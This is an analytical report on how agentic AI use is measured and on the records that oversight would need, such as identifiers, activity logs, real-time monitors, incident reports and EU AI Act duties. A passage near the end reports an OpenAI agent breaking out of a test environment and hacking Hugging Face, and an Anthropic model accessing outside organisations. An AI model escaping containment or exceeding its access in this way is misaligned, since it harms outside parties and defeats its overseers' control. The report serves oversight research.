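The first two gaps are probably the largest for a gateway. Adding every ChatGPT conversation to OpenRouter's traffic would lower the agentic share, while adding all Claude Code subscription use would raise it. The chat apps would dominate if the share were measured by users, but the coding products could easily outweigh them if it were measured by tokens, because one coding session can use tens of millions of tokens.

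The effect of leaving out cloud resale is harder to judge. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud may use it for a support chatbot, overnight document processing or coding agents. Large firms often buy this way because they already have a contract and security approval. Leaving them out makes the published agentic share too high if they adopt agents more cautiously than start-ups do, or too low if their engineers adopted coding agents early.

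Use on private machines is even less visible because it doesn't appear in anyone else's logs, whether a hobbyist is running an open model at home for roleplay or a hospital is running one to keep records on site. Home use probably leans towards chat, since agents process long inputs and make many requests, which is slow on a home computer, but companies with their own servers don't have that constraint.

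These sources also cover China poorly. Stein notes that neither ChatGPT nor Claude.ai is available there, and that accounts billed in China produce about 6% of OpenRouter's tokens, although the country has about a fifth of the world's workers. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that Chinese laboratories with open models supplied more than half of the tokens it tracked by April 2026, but that share doesn't measure use in China, because most of OpenRouter's customers are elsewhere.

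A laboratory has far more traffic than a gateway, but only from people who chose its models. PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* reports an estimate from France's competition authority that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic held more than 84% of the global agent market in May 2026. Comparable figures from those three companies would cover most agent use. OpenAI and Anthropic have published a lot, but OpenAI counts Codex's output tokens and Anthropic samples tool calls, so nobody can add their results together.

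### Who benefits from a rising figure

OpenRouter earns a flat fee of about 5% of what customers spend, according to Asplund, and agentic keys accounted for 54% of that spending in November. Its appeal to investors therefore depends mostly on growth in agent use. Many investors were watching the company in August 2026, when its figures on agents spread widely. On August 16, Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026) reported that Stripe would buy the company, which had reportedly been valued at $1.3 billion months earlier. Five days later, Albergotti's *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion* (2026) reported the higher price of $8 billion.

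OpenRouter therefore had a reason to publish its most striking figures, such as token shares and ratios that leave out the mixed class, though none of this shows that it adjusted any figures. The shares of requests, which are far lower, came later.

Laboratories sell agents too, and those that regulators are watching also benefit from evidence that people supervise their agents. This second interest may affect different numbers than the interest in sales does. Anthropic's estimate that a human was involved in 73% of tool calls is evidence of this kind, though Anthropic treats it as an upper bound.

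The source of a figure can also get lost when others repeat it. PPC Land described a16z's August newsletter as carrying "no vendor claim", but the newsletter's figures on agents were OpenRouter's measurements of its own platform, and a16z had co-written OpenRouter's 2025 study.

### Definitions that outsiders can't rerun

OpenRouter publishes enough data for outsiders to check some of its claims. Codesota used a year of public weekly totals to recalculate each model developer's market share, and pointed out that token counts understate the share of companies whose tokens cost 10 to 30 times as much. Outsiders cannot recalculate the agentic share, because neither the labels on the keys nor the weights behind them are public.

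The definition also changed between editions. The 2025 study counted tokens in requests that finished with a tool call, while the 2026 edition scores whole keys. Stein puts the first measure at about 15% of tokens by late 2025, and the second gives 8% for October 2025 and 19% for December. The two methods agree fairly well, which gives both some support, but a chart joining the old 15% to a later 79% would mix two quantities.

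The 15% also weakens the 2025 study's claim that agentic use had become the new default. Agentic use was growing quickly from a small share by the study's own measure.

A press release from AI.cc (2026), a gateway in Singapore, is a much less reliable source, because the company sells infrastructure for agents and uses the release to advise readers to adopt its agent framework "or an equivalent". The company announced in May 2026 that "agent-pattern" requests were growing by 680% a year and forecast that they would reach 54% of its enterprise customers' tokens by September.

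The release cites 2.4 billion API calls from more than 8,000 accounts and defines agent-pattern use by three signs: more than five exchanges in a session, a tool call, and a loop in which the model corrects itself. Traffic with all three signs is agent-pattern, and traffic with one or two is "semi-agentic". But the release also classifies ordinary multi-turn chats without tools as conversational, so a six-exchange chat without tools counts as both semi-agentic and conversational. The release doesn't explain how AI.cc detects self-correction, which is difficult even with the full text of a linked session.

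The numbers don't fit together either. The release gives 23% as agents' share of tokens and later as their share of requests, while also stating that agents use far more tokens per task. The 680% is an annualised rate based on January to April, so the number of requests may only have doubled in those four months. The forecast doesn't follow from the published growth rates:

| Class | Share of tokens, first quarter | Annualised growth | Share by the end of September at that growth |
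|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-pattern | 23% | 680% | 37% |
| Semi-agentic | 26% | 310% | 28% |
| Conversational | 51% | 94% | 35% |

In the last column, each class grows at its stated rate from the middle of the first quarter. Agents reach 37%, not the 54% that AI.cc forecasts. AI.cc claims to have allowed for slower growth, which should have put its forecast below 37%. The release refers readers to a separate report for the full methodology and does not by itself support either the 680% or the 54%.

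### Vendor data in official publications

Public bodies use vendor data as well. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, published a chart titled *AI use on OpenRouter* (2026). The title names the source, and the agency has good reason to follow token volumes, since they affect demand for electricity. But the page offers the chart only as an image, with no data to download. Its open licence lets anyone reprint the chart, but readers can't recalculate the figures without the data. A policy paper that cites the IEA for such a figure gives it authority based on the agency's name rather than on any check of the numbers.

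There is still a strong case for using these figures, because often no other data exists. Only the companies that handle the traffic hold the logs, and they can't simply release them, because the logs contain customers' private text and commercial secrets. UK AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, which summarizes Stein's study, notes that "little public data exists on where and how agents are being deployed".

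Some vendors also acknowledge gaps in what they know. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, Anthropic acknowledges that the non-interactive use it excludes is "a substantial share of activity". It also says its labels are hard to validate because sessions may be too long and complex for human reviewers to judge reliably. Anthropic compared the labels with automatic records of code changes and found changes in more than 90% of the sessions its model had labelled as creating or modifying code. This check is useful, but it depends on Anthropic's access to both sets of data.

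OpenRouter has promised to keep providing "open signals" about how people use models, whoever owns it. Publishing the weights used to calculate its score would be an easy way to keep that promise.

### What websites can tell about their visitors

Agents that book flights or fill shopping baskets visit websites, so website owners can study them without API logs. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, runs a system called Precursor that analyses visitors' behaviour, including cursor movements, throughout a session. In one 24-hour period, Precursor made 206 million evaluations across 73,438 zones, which are roughly equivalent to websites. Cloudflare found from these data that behaviour often shifts between human and agentic within a session, for example when a shopper chooses a product and leaves the checkout to an assistant.

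Cloudflare's post is independent evidence that traffic can't always be classed as either "human" or "agentic", because a single visit can include both. It doesn't measure the agentic share, because Cloudflare doesn't report how many sessions switched between the two or how many were agentic throughout. The post also promotes Cloudflare's detection products, so, like the gateway figures, it comes from a company with a commercial interest in the subject.

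Broader web statistics are easy to misuse as measures of AI agent use. PPC Land, citing an advertising trade body, reports Cloudflare data showing that automated requests reached 57.5% of web-page requests in June 2026. That total includes requests from search engines, scrapers and other software unrelated to AI agents. Even the narrower category of AI bots, which made up 8.7% of web-page traffic in 2025, includes crawlers that collect training data.

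*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tests whether a website can tell browsing agents from people. The researchers built a test site with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Seven commercial and open-source agents made about 1,000 runs each, and 56 undergraduates made another 546. The researchers recorded 418 browser features and 50 features of how each visitor typed, scrolled and used the mouse, then trained a classifier to name the agent or recognise a person.

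The table gives F1 scores, which combine how often a label is right with the share of each class that the classifier finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Features | Familiar tasks | Task left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser only | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour only | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

In these conditions agents were easy to recognise, and with both kinds of feature the classifier needed only about a minute of activity to approach its best performance. The fall in the last column is more relevant to the open web, where most tasks are unfamiliar. The classifier also covered only these seven agents, and the researchers don't claim it can identify new ones. They expect detection to become harder as agents behave more like people.

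The perfect score does not prove that the method can measure a share accurately. The test set was a fifth of the data, so it contained only about 109 human runs. No errors in 109 runs is compatible with a true error rate of up to 2.7%. On a website where 1% of visitors are agents, that rate would produce a measured share of 3.7%. Students are also a narrow sample of web users, and the same student's runs may have appeared in both the training and test data.

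Existing tools did much worse. Cloudflare's free bot controls fully blocked only one of the seven agents, probably because it identified itself. Website statistics that rely on agents to identify themselves therefore probably undercount them, perhaps by a lot. Precursor may do better, but the team didn't test it.

### Public tool servers

Stein studied agents' tools rather than the agents themselves. Many developers connect agents to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools, for example to read a calendar or control a browser. Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers and used Claude to sort them into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model.

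Action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mostly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a computer. Action tools made up only 36% of published tools, so the rise depends on which tools people chose to install. Fourteen human experts agreed with Claude's classification of tools into the three types 81% of the time. That leaves a fair number of errors, but they would have to change a great deal over time to create such a large trend.

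"Use" here means downloads, which Stein could match to only 3,854 of the servers. A download records an installation, and a developer may install a tool once and call it 10,000 times or never. An automated system may install the same tool again each time it starts a new virtual machine. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. The data leave out servers that run remotely and the ready-made connections in chat apps, through which many people without programming experience would use such tools.

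Nobody can convert the 65% into an agentic share either, because the dataset contains only tools for agents and so has no conversational use in the denominator. The study shows that agents are getting more tools for acting on the world. The API figures can't show this because the finish reason is the same for a search and a payment.

Public tools may also be an early sign of what ordinary users will do later. A developer published an unofficial server for Google Calendar in December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to Claude.ai the following April, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August.

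### Traces in code repositories

Coding agents leave traces in the projects they work on. Many projects contain a file of instructions for an agent, such as `CLAUDE.md`, and some agents sign their commits (saved sets of changes) as co-authors. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched for these traces in 128,018 projects on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. They included only projects with at least ten stars from users, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code.

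By February 21, 2026, they had found traces of agents in 22% of the projects. They also estimated a higher share, 29%, because agents can leave one kind of trace without the other. Only 61% of projects with agent files had commits that matched an agent. If the same share holds for projects that used agents but had no such files, about 21,000 projects used agents, of which 12,951 had matching commits.

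The method seems to produce few false alarms. The team checked nearly 1,200 of the files, commits and code submissions that the method had flagged, and only nine were clear mistakes. Missed agents are a bigger problem, because some leave no label.

Repeating the search gives a trend measured the same way each time, which the API figures mostly lack. The first row comes from the team's paper *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), and the last two come from the follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026).

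| Projects | Date of search | Share with agent traces |
|---|---|---|
| Established | October 2025 | 15% to 19% |
| Established | February 2026 | 22% to 29% |
| Established | April 2026 | 26% to 33% |
| Created since the end of August 2025 | April 2026 | 72% to 76% |

The last row needs caution. A new project had to reach 100 commits within about seven months to qualify, and projects that use agents may get there sooner. Many of the new projects are tools for AI agents, whose developers are not typical. One person had agent traces in 110 of them, more than Microsoft, though that is under 1% of the sample.

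However, the count probably misses more agents in new projects than in old ones. The median commit that Robbes and colleagues classified as human added 10 lines in established projects and 29 in new ones. They find it implausible that people had started writing so much more by hand, and suspect agents wrote many of these commits without signing them.

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the share of GitHub projects with coding agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. In the GitHub data, the share among established projects had risen by only about three quarters by April. Including new projects, the share was between 31% and 37%, about twice the October level. Assuming growth continued over the next two months, Anthropic's statement looks about right.

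### Agreement on direction, less on size

Every source that reports a trend shows a rise. OpenRouter's agentic share of tokens, the share of GitHub projects with agent traces and the share of tool downloads that are for tools that let agents act have all increased. The GitHub trend is especially helpful because Robbes and colleagues don't sell agents, describe their method in detail and found the growth in public records. It is very unlikely that the rise in the API figures comes only from labelling changes or marketing.

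OpenRouter's agentic share of tokens rose almost tenfold between October 2025 and November 2026, while the share of established GitHub projects with agent traces less than doubled between October and April. There is little reason to expect these increases to match. A project counts after a single signed commit, much as a person counts as a Codex user after a single trial, but token use keeps rising as existing users give agents more to do. The GitHub data also show some of this heavier use. Among projects with agent traces, agents contributed to more than a fifth of commits in 41% of new projects and 21% of established ones.

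The sources that agree on direction also cover a narrower group of people than their number suggests. Every project in the GitHub studies is software, software accounts for about 90% of the downloads in Stein's data, and programming is the largest use of OpenRouter. All three sources mostly follow developers, often the same ones. There is hardly any outside evidence to compare with the API figures for shops, hospitals or government offices. Cloudflare's data might supply some, since Precursor already runs on tens of thousands of websites, but the company would have to publish a count of agentic sessions and the count's error rate.

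## What oversight of deployed agents would need to record

A regulator or safety team that supervises agents needs to know more than how much traffic they produce. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes the missing information as "where, why, how, and by whom" agents are used. An overseer needs answers to at least six questions, and can get hardly any of them from the agentic share of tokens.

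| Question | What a token share shows | Record that would help |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents are running? | Only whether their traffic is growing relative to other traffic | Agent and session identifiers |
| For whom? | Nothing, unless the publisher splits it by type of customer | Identifiers linked to an account |
| With what permissions? | Nothing | The agent's code and settings |
| Which irreversible actions do they take? | Nothing | Activity logs |
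| Who supervises them, and how? | Nothing | Logs of approvals and interruptions |
| What has gone wrong? | Nothing | Incident reports |

Token volume can't even give a rough count of agents. A trillion agentic tokens could come from about 30,000 sessions like Willison's 52-minute one with Codex, or from more than 800,000 tasks of the size assumed for the invented platform.

Anthropic's labels for tool calls come closer to what oversight would need, because they cover safeguards, human involvement and irreversible actions. But Claude had to infer all three from single requests. Recording these facts when the agent acts would be more reliable, and researchers have proposed several ways to do this.

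### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier is a label showing that an AI agent produced an output. On an API request, it could be a simple header, like the ones web browsers already send. Chan and colleagues leave three choices open: which outputs carry the label, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved. For example, a bank might need a label on payments but not on balance checks.

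The identifier can also point to an "agent card" with details such as the agent's tools, permissions and goal, the results of safety tests on its model, and the people and companies responsible for it. If several people report that an agent is running a financial scam, a regulator could use the identifier on the transactions to find the card, then ask the company that runs the agent to investigate it or shut it down.

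*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends persistent identifiers for individual agents, not just for types of agent or models, so that investigators can tell identical subagents apart. These identifiers would complicate counting agents. A coding agent and its ten subagents would have eleven identifiers, and a product that creates a new agent for every task would add an identifier with each task. A published count would therefore need to separate lead agents from subagents and give the period it covers.

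The company that runs the agent would normally issue the identifier and hold the card. The risk to users' privacy depends on who else can read them. A bank already knows its customer, so an identifier on a payment reveals little. But if all websites could read the same permanent identifier, they could use it to track an agent's user across the web.

### Session identifiers and common fields

Providers currently have to rebuild sessions from text, timing and optional fields. The software that runs the agent could save them this work by creating an identifier at the start of a task and sending it with every request. The identifier would have to stay the same when the software summarises the history, starts a subagent or switches to another company's model.

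*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which each of five agents writes its own log, so following a request means joining the logs of every agent it reached. The logs could be linked directly if the agents passed along a shared identifier for the trace, which is a record of the timed steps in one job. Drupal, a system for building websites, already has a thread identifier that a lead agent shares with its subagents. But according to *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, a proposed change to Drupal, the software stores the identifier in undocumented tags, and every dashboard needs its own grouping logic. No existing tool could read one recent addition to the tags.

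OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has a draft set of common field names for AI. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives chats, agent runs and tool executions different operation names. If companies used these names consistently, an analyst could count agent runs directly instead of guessing from finish reasons. The conventions also cover token counts, cached tokens and finish reasons, and they leave out message text by default.

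The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions make the most useful fields for oversight conditional. Software has to record an agent's identifier only "if applicable" and a conversation's identifier only "when available", so a log can follow the conventions without either. None of the required or recommended fields for an agent run shows whether a person approved an action or whether anyone could undo it. The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and still had no official release by August 21.

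Only the company that runs the agent has these records unless it shares them. They pose little privacy risk because a random session identifier contains no information about the user, although anyone who has two logs with the same identifier can combine them.

### Activity logs

An activity log records an agent's inputs and actions. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), which presents a research tool for auditing agents, illustrates how much a complete log can contain. The tool saves the system prompt, the full context before each model call, every tool definition and tool call, and every change to the agent's memory and files. It also saves both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported, because a name doesn't always refer to the same underlying model.

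With such a log, an investigator can read the exact input the agent had when it made a mistake. But in a hospital or law firm, the log would contain patients' records or clients' letters, probably in many copies, because the agent resends its history with each request.

A log without this content is safer but may not explain much. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, describes identifiers, timestamps and status codes as insufficient without the inputs and results they refer to. An agent's written reasoning can't replace these inputs and results because, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out, it might not match how the agent operates.

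Deciding how long to keep the log is also difficult. Chan and colleagues give the example of a hiring agent whose bias becomes apparent only after it has screened applicants for a long time. A user may also replace an agent with a new one that has the same memory, so the log may need to outlast the agent. Some platforms keep much less, such as Agentverse, a service that hosts agents. According to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), it offered developers only a rolling window of recent log entries, with no searchable history.

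The services an agent uses, the company that runs the agent and the model provider can each keep a log. A payment service's log is better evidence that a payment happened than the model provider's log, which may contain only the model's request to pay.

### Real-time monitoring

Software can also check an agent's actions as they happen, without storing them. Chan and colleagues compare this to a messaging app that automatically deletes harmful messages but keeps no chat history. A monitor could block a tool the agent has no permission to use, stop the agent from leaking a password, or pause a large payment until the user confirms it, as banks do when they suspect fraud.

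Automated monitoring that doesn't store text suits customers who refuse to let a provider keep theirs, and some cloud companies already combine no-logging options with automated checks for abuse. But a monitor catches only the problems it was set up to recognise. It would detect a breached spending limit far more easily than gradual bias in hiring. If it keeps no records at all, it also can't supply evidence later or count how often it intervened.

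Monitoring several agents together could reveal problems that no single agent's behaviour would, such as agents colluding to raise prices in step. A monitor would need identifiers to tell the agents apart, and someone would have to combine data from competing companies.

### Inspecting an agent's code

Permissions are easier to find in an agent's code than in its traffic. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, a team that included researchers from GitHub and the Centre for the Governance of AI, tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Three researchers read the code and rated each application on five attributes:

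- what actions the agents can take
- how far their environment restricts them
- whether developers have fixed or limited how the agents interact
- when the agents consult a person
- how well people can see what the agents are doing

Some of this information is explicit in the code. AutoGen's human-input setting has three values: always, never, and only when the agent is about to stop. Eight of the ten applications got the highest rating for actions, meaning their agents could run arbitrary code. Seven got the highest autonomy rating for human input, which the scale defines as never consulting the user.

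The raters agreed reasonably well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Kappa was only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers add their own tools outside the framework. This is a serious weakness because an overseer would most want to know what an agent can do.

Human oversight was also hard to rate. The applications Dream Team and GraphRAG each have one subagent that consults a person and others that don't, yet Dream Team was rated as never consulting the user and GraphRAG as always doing so. This may be because the person is a fallback in Dream Team and the main source of input in GraphRAG, but a single rating doesn't show this difference.

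Code inspection intrudes least on privacy of all these methods because it needs no user data, and it can be done before anyone runs the agent. It can't show how many people use an agent or what they ask it to do. It also depends on access to the code, which is easy to get for open-source projects but requires permission or legal authority for most commercial ones.

### Incident reports

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already sets a format for incident reports from companies whose models could pose large-scale risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a company that signs the code must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The company's report covers the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. The company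 then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm alliance act legal, explains that evidence of what led to an incident is often scattered among several parties and easily overwritten before the provider hears about it. The European Commission therefore considers it essential for providers to keep records before anything goes wrong.

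Incident reports also need a denominator, since ten incidents in a million agent runs would be much more worrying than ten in a billion. Either the number of runs or the number of irreversible actions would be suitable, but the number of tokens would not. If caching and longer histories doubled the tokens per run, incidents per token would halve even though agents were no safer.

### One purchase in four sets of records

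An invented example shows how these records would fit together. An office manager asks a purchasing agent for 40 reams of printer paper.

1. The lead agent, which runs on provider A's model, needs a price. The company's software starts a subagent on a cheaper model from provider B.
2. The software fetches a supplier's web page and sends it to provider B in a single request. The page offers paper for €25 a box, with five reams to a box. The subagent answers "€25, in stock" and leaves out the box size.
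3. The lead agent proposes an order for "40 × printer paper, €1,000", and the manager approves it without noticing the mistake.
4. The payment service pays the supplier €1,000, and 200 reams arrive. The company needed eight boxes, for €200.

| Party | What it can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider A | The request for 40 reams, the subagent's answer, the tool call that requests payment | The box size, the manager's approval |
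| Provider B | The supplier's page with the box size, the subagent's answer | How many reams the manager wanted, the order |
| Payment service | The amount, the supplier, the company's account | Why the company paid, and perhaps that an agent was involved |
| The company | Every step, if its software kept a log | How the models arrived at their answers |

Neither provider could find the mistake alone, because provider A's log contains the quantity and provider B's contains the box size. They would also classify the job differently. Provider A would see tool calls and label its part agentic, while provider B would see a single request with an ordinary finish reason, which looks like chat. An overseer who added their session counts together would count one agent task as one agent session and one conversation.

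A shared task identifier would connect the records. The company's software could create one when the manager makes the request, then send it to both providers and attach it to the payment. An investigator could then ask each company for the records with that identifier. Without it, the investigator would have to match records by account and time, which might work for an isolated order but not for hundreds placed at once.

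To protect privacy, the company could give each party a different random identifier and keep the list that matches them. The providers and the payment service then couldn't combine their logs without the company's help. But an investigation would also depend on the company, which may itself be under suspicion, so a regulator would need the power to demand the list.

An agent identifier would show the payment service that software placed the order, and an approval record would show exactly what text the manager saw. A real-time monitor with a €500 limit would have paused the payment, but the manager had already approved the amount once and might well have approved it again.

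### What current rules require

The EU has the most developed rules, although they don't treat agents as a separate category. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* gives the European Commission's preliminary view that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover agents. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* that the EU lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky warned that the definition may not capture what agents do autonomously.

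| Start date | Rule | What an overseer would learn about agents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models | Answers from individual model providers, when it asks |
| August 2, 2026 | AI systems that deal with people must tell them so | Nothing, because the notice goes to the person |
| December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | High-risk systems must record events automatically, and organisations that use them must keep the logs | What agents did in high-risk uses |

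The later dates depend on the type of high-risk system and come from a law that took effect on July 27, 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, the law extended the original deadlines.

The high-risk rules are the closest to what an overseer needs. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events that help identify risks and monitor their operation. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations using such systems to assign competent people to oversee them, keep any logs under their control for at least six months and report serious incidents immediately. That minimum may be too short for the hiring agent whose bias emerges slowly.

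An agent that buys office paper probably isn't high-risk, so its owner wouldn't have these duties even in 2028. The duty to tell people about AI may not apply either. According to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, guidance from an industry foundation, that duty doesn't cover an agent that only talks to another machine. None of the rules in the table requires the shared identifier that would connect the four sets of records.

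The European Commission's powers over model providers are broader. *Article 91* of the Act lets it request documents and information to check whether a provider complies. If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model with help from independent experts and access through an API or the source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a provider can be fined for withholding information or giving misleading answers. In principle, the Commission could ask OpenAI or Anthropic how many agent sessions they serve, if it could connect the question to compliance. These powers cover providers of general-purpose models, so they probably don't reach a gateway that only passes requests to other companies' models.

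The first test of these powers concerns agents that had not been deployed. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The Commission's AI Office asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

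*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Published agentic shares wouldn't help here, because they describe customer traffic, which leaves out a laboratory's internal tests. Chan and colleagues include internal use in their definition of deployment, partly because an organisation may rely on agents it never offers to the public.

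California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. These reports cover rare and severe events, so they wouldn't provide a count of agents or a record of their ordinary actions.

Private standards go further on some points, though they bind only the companies that adopt them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends recording an agent's full chain of actions, including handoffs to other agents, and notes that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires this.

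### Agents on privately run models

An agent that runs on a downloaded open model sends no requests to a provider, so an overseer has no API log, account or bill to examine. A company that runs such an agent can choose to keep its own logs. The EU AI Act would require those logs for high-risk uses, but its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

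Such an agent still needs computing power and usually needs outside services. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could look for very large deployments and ask the customer for proof of monitoring. Banks and other services could refuse agents without a trusted identifier. Neither method would reliably catch a small agent that uses an ordinary website as a person would.

An employer can also search its own computers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents an open-source program that looks for unapproved agents on Windows machines by combining weak signs, such as running processes, network connections and recent address lookups. It is meant to find even a short script that calls a model's API. Because it relies partly on connections to remote services, an agent whose model runs on the same machine would presumably be harder to find. A regulator couldn't install such a program on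 everyone's computer, and few people would want that.

Provider-based records will miss some of the agents that matter most, because someone who plans to misuse an agent has a good reason to avoid providers. They would still cover a lot of ordinary use. Chan and colleagues expected agents that depend on providers to make up a substantial part of all agent activity, since the most capable models were available only through providers. This argument weakens as open models improve.

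### Privacy, registries and human approval

Recording more about agents means recording more about the people who use them. If people let agents handle their shopping, letters and finances, the agents' logs would reveal much of their private lives. Governments could use such logs for surveillance, and thieves could steal them. Chan and colleagues propose matching the detail to the risk, with totals for most purposes and identifiable records only when an investigator can show a compelling need. The US regulator of futures markets similarly collects traders' identities only for trades above a certain size.

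Nobody knows in advance which records an investigation will need. If the company in the purchasing example kept only times, tool names and identifiers, an investigator could see that it had bought too much paper but not why. As a reasonable compromise, the company could keep the text for a limited time and give overseers only counts and identifiers unless something goes wrong. This still leaves sensitive text on the company's servers, but most of it will be there anyway, in emails and order records.

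Who should hold the records is also disputed. A central registry would make agents easier to count and their owners easier to find. But it would also let one body see a large part of people's lives, and a rule that only registered agents may use important services could force people to rely on a few large companies. Chan and colleagues suggest a decentralised alternative modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates. A similar body could certify agent identifiers for anyone, including people who run their own agents. The researchers acknowledge that a voluntary system wouldn't reveal malicious use and that not everyone would join.

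An authority can investigate without a registry if each company keeps its part of the records and the authority can request them. Counting agents requires figures from every company, but these can be totals. The case for a registry is therefore strongest for a few dangerous uses, such as ordering pathogens or hazardous chemicals, where an overseer may want to know about each agent before it acts.

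Anthropic argues that it is too early for rules to require particular forms of supervision, such as a person's approval for every action. Its evidence is that experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and step in. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from fewer approval requirements. But the purchasing example supports its argument, since the manager approved the order and the mistake still went through.

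Requiring approval makes more sense before an irreversible action, such as a large payment, than before an agent's code changes, which programmers can usually undo. Approvals also leave a record, so Anthropic's standard, which doesn't require approval of each step, would be harder to audit. Companies could record whether an agent had a stop button, how often people used it and how long the agent took to stop. Article 26 of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, already fits Anthropic's view fairly well because it requires competent oversight but not approval of each step.

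### A minimum standard for published shares

Most of these records will take years to build. Publishers could improve the agentic share much sooner, using data they already have.

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Definition | The exact rule for the label, including any weights and thresholds, and what happens to mixed and automated traffic |
| Unit | Requests, tokens and accounts side by side, with cached tokens separate |
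| Coverage | Which products, customers and regions the figure includes, and which it leaves out |
| Error rates | Sensitivity and specificity in the same unit as the share, from a recent sample |
| Concentration | The largest account's share, or a range, and the result without it |
| Comparison series | The same traffic under an unchanged definition, next to any new one |
| Outside audit | Who checked the figure, what they could see and what they found |

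When OpenRouter changed its method, it stopped publishing its old measure, which was based on finish reasons. If it had kept that measure as a comparison series alongside its account scores, readers could see how much of the later growth appears in both. The old rule needs only metadata, so continuing it would add little expense or privacy risk. A publisher needs the newer series too, because a fixed definition becomes outdated as agents change.

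Customers have little to gain from changing how a gateway classifies them in its statistics, even if the exact rule is published. Some companies will still object that publishing the rule makes it easier to game, which is a real concern for systems that detect fraud or abuse. The objection would be much stronger here if a publisher later used the label to charge agents more or restrict them. The publisher could then show the rule to an auditor instead of the public.

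An auditor could measure the error rates independently, and only the results would have to leave the company. An auditor that depends on the company for future work has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could choose the auditor instead, but it might need new authority, because the Commission's power to appoint experts under Article 92 is for evaluating models, not for checking usage statistics.
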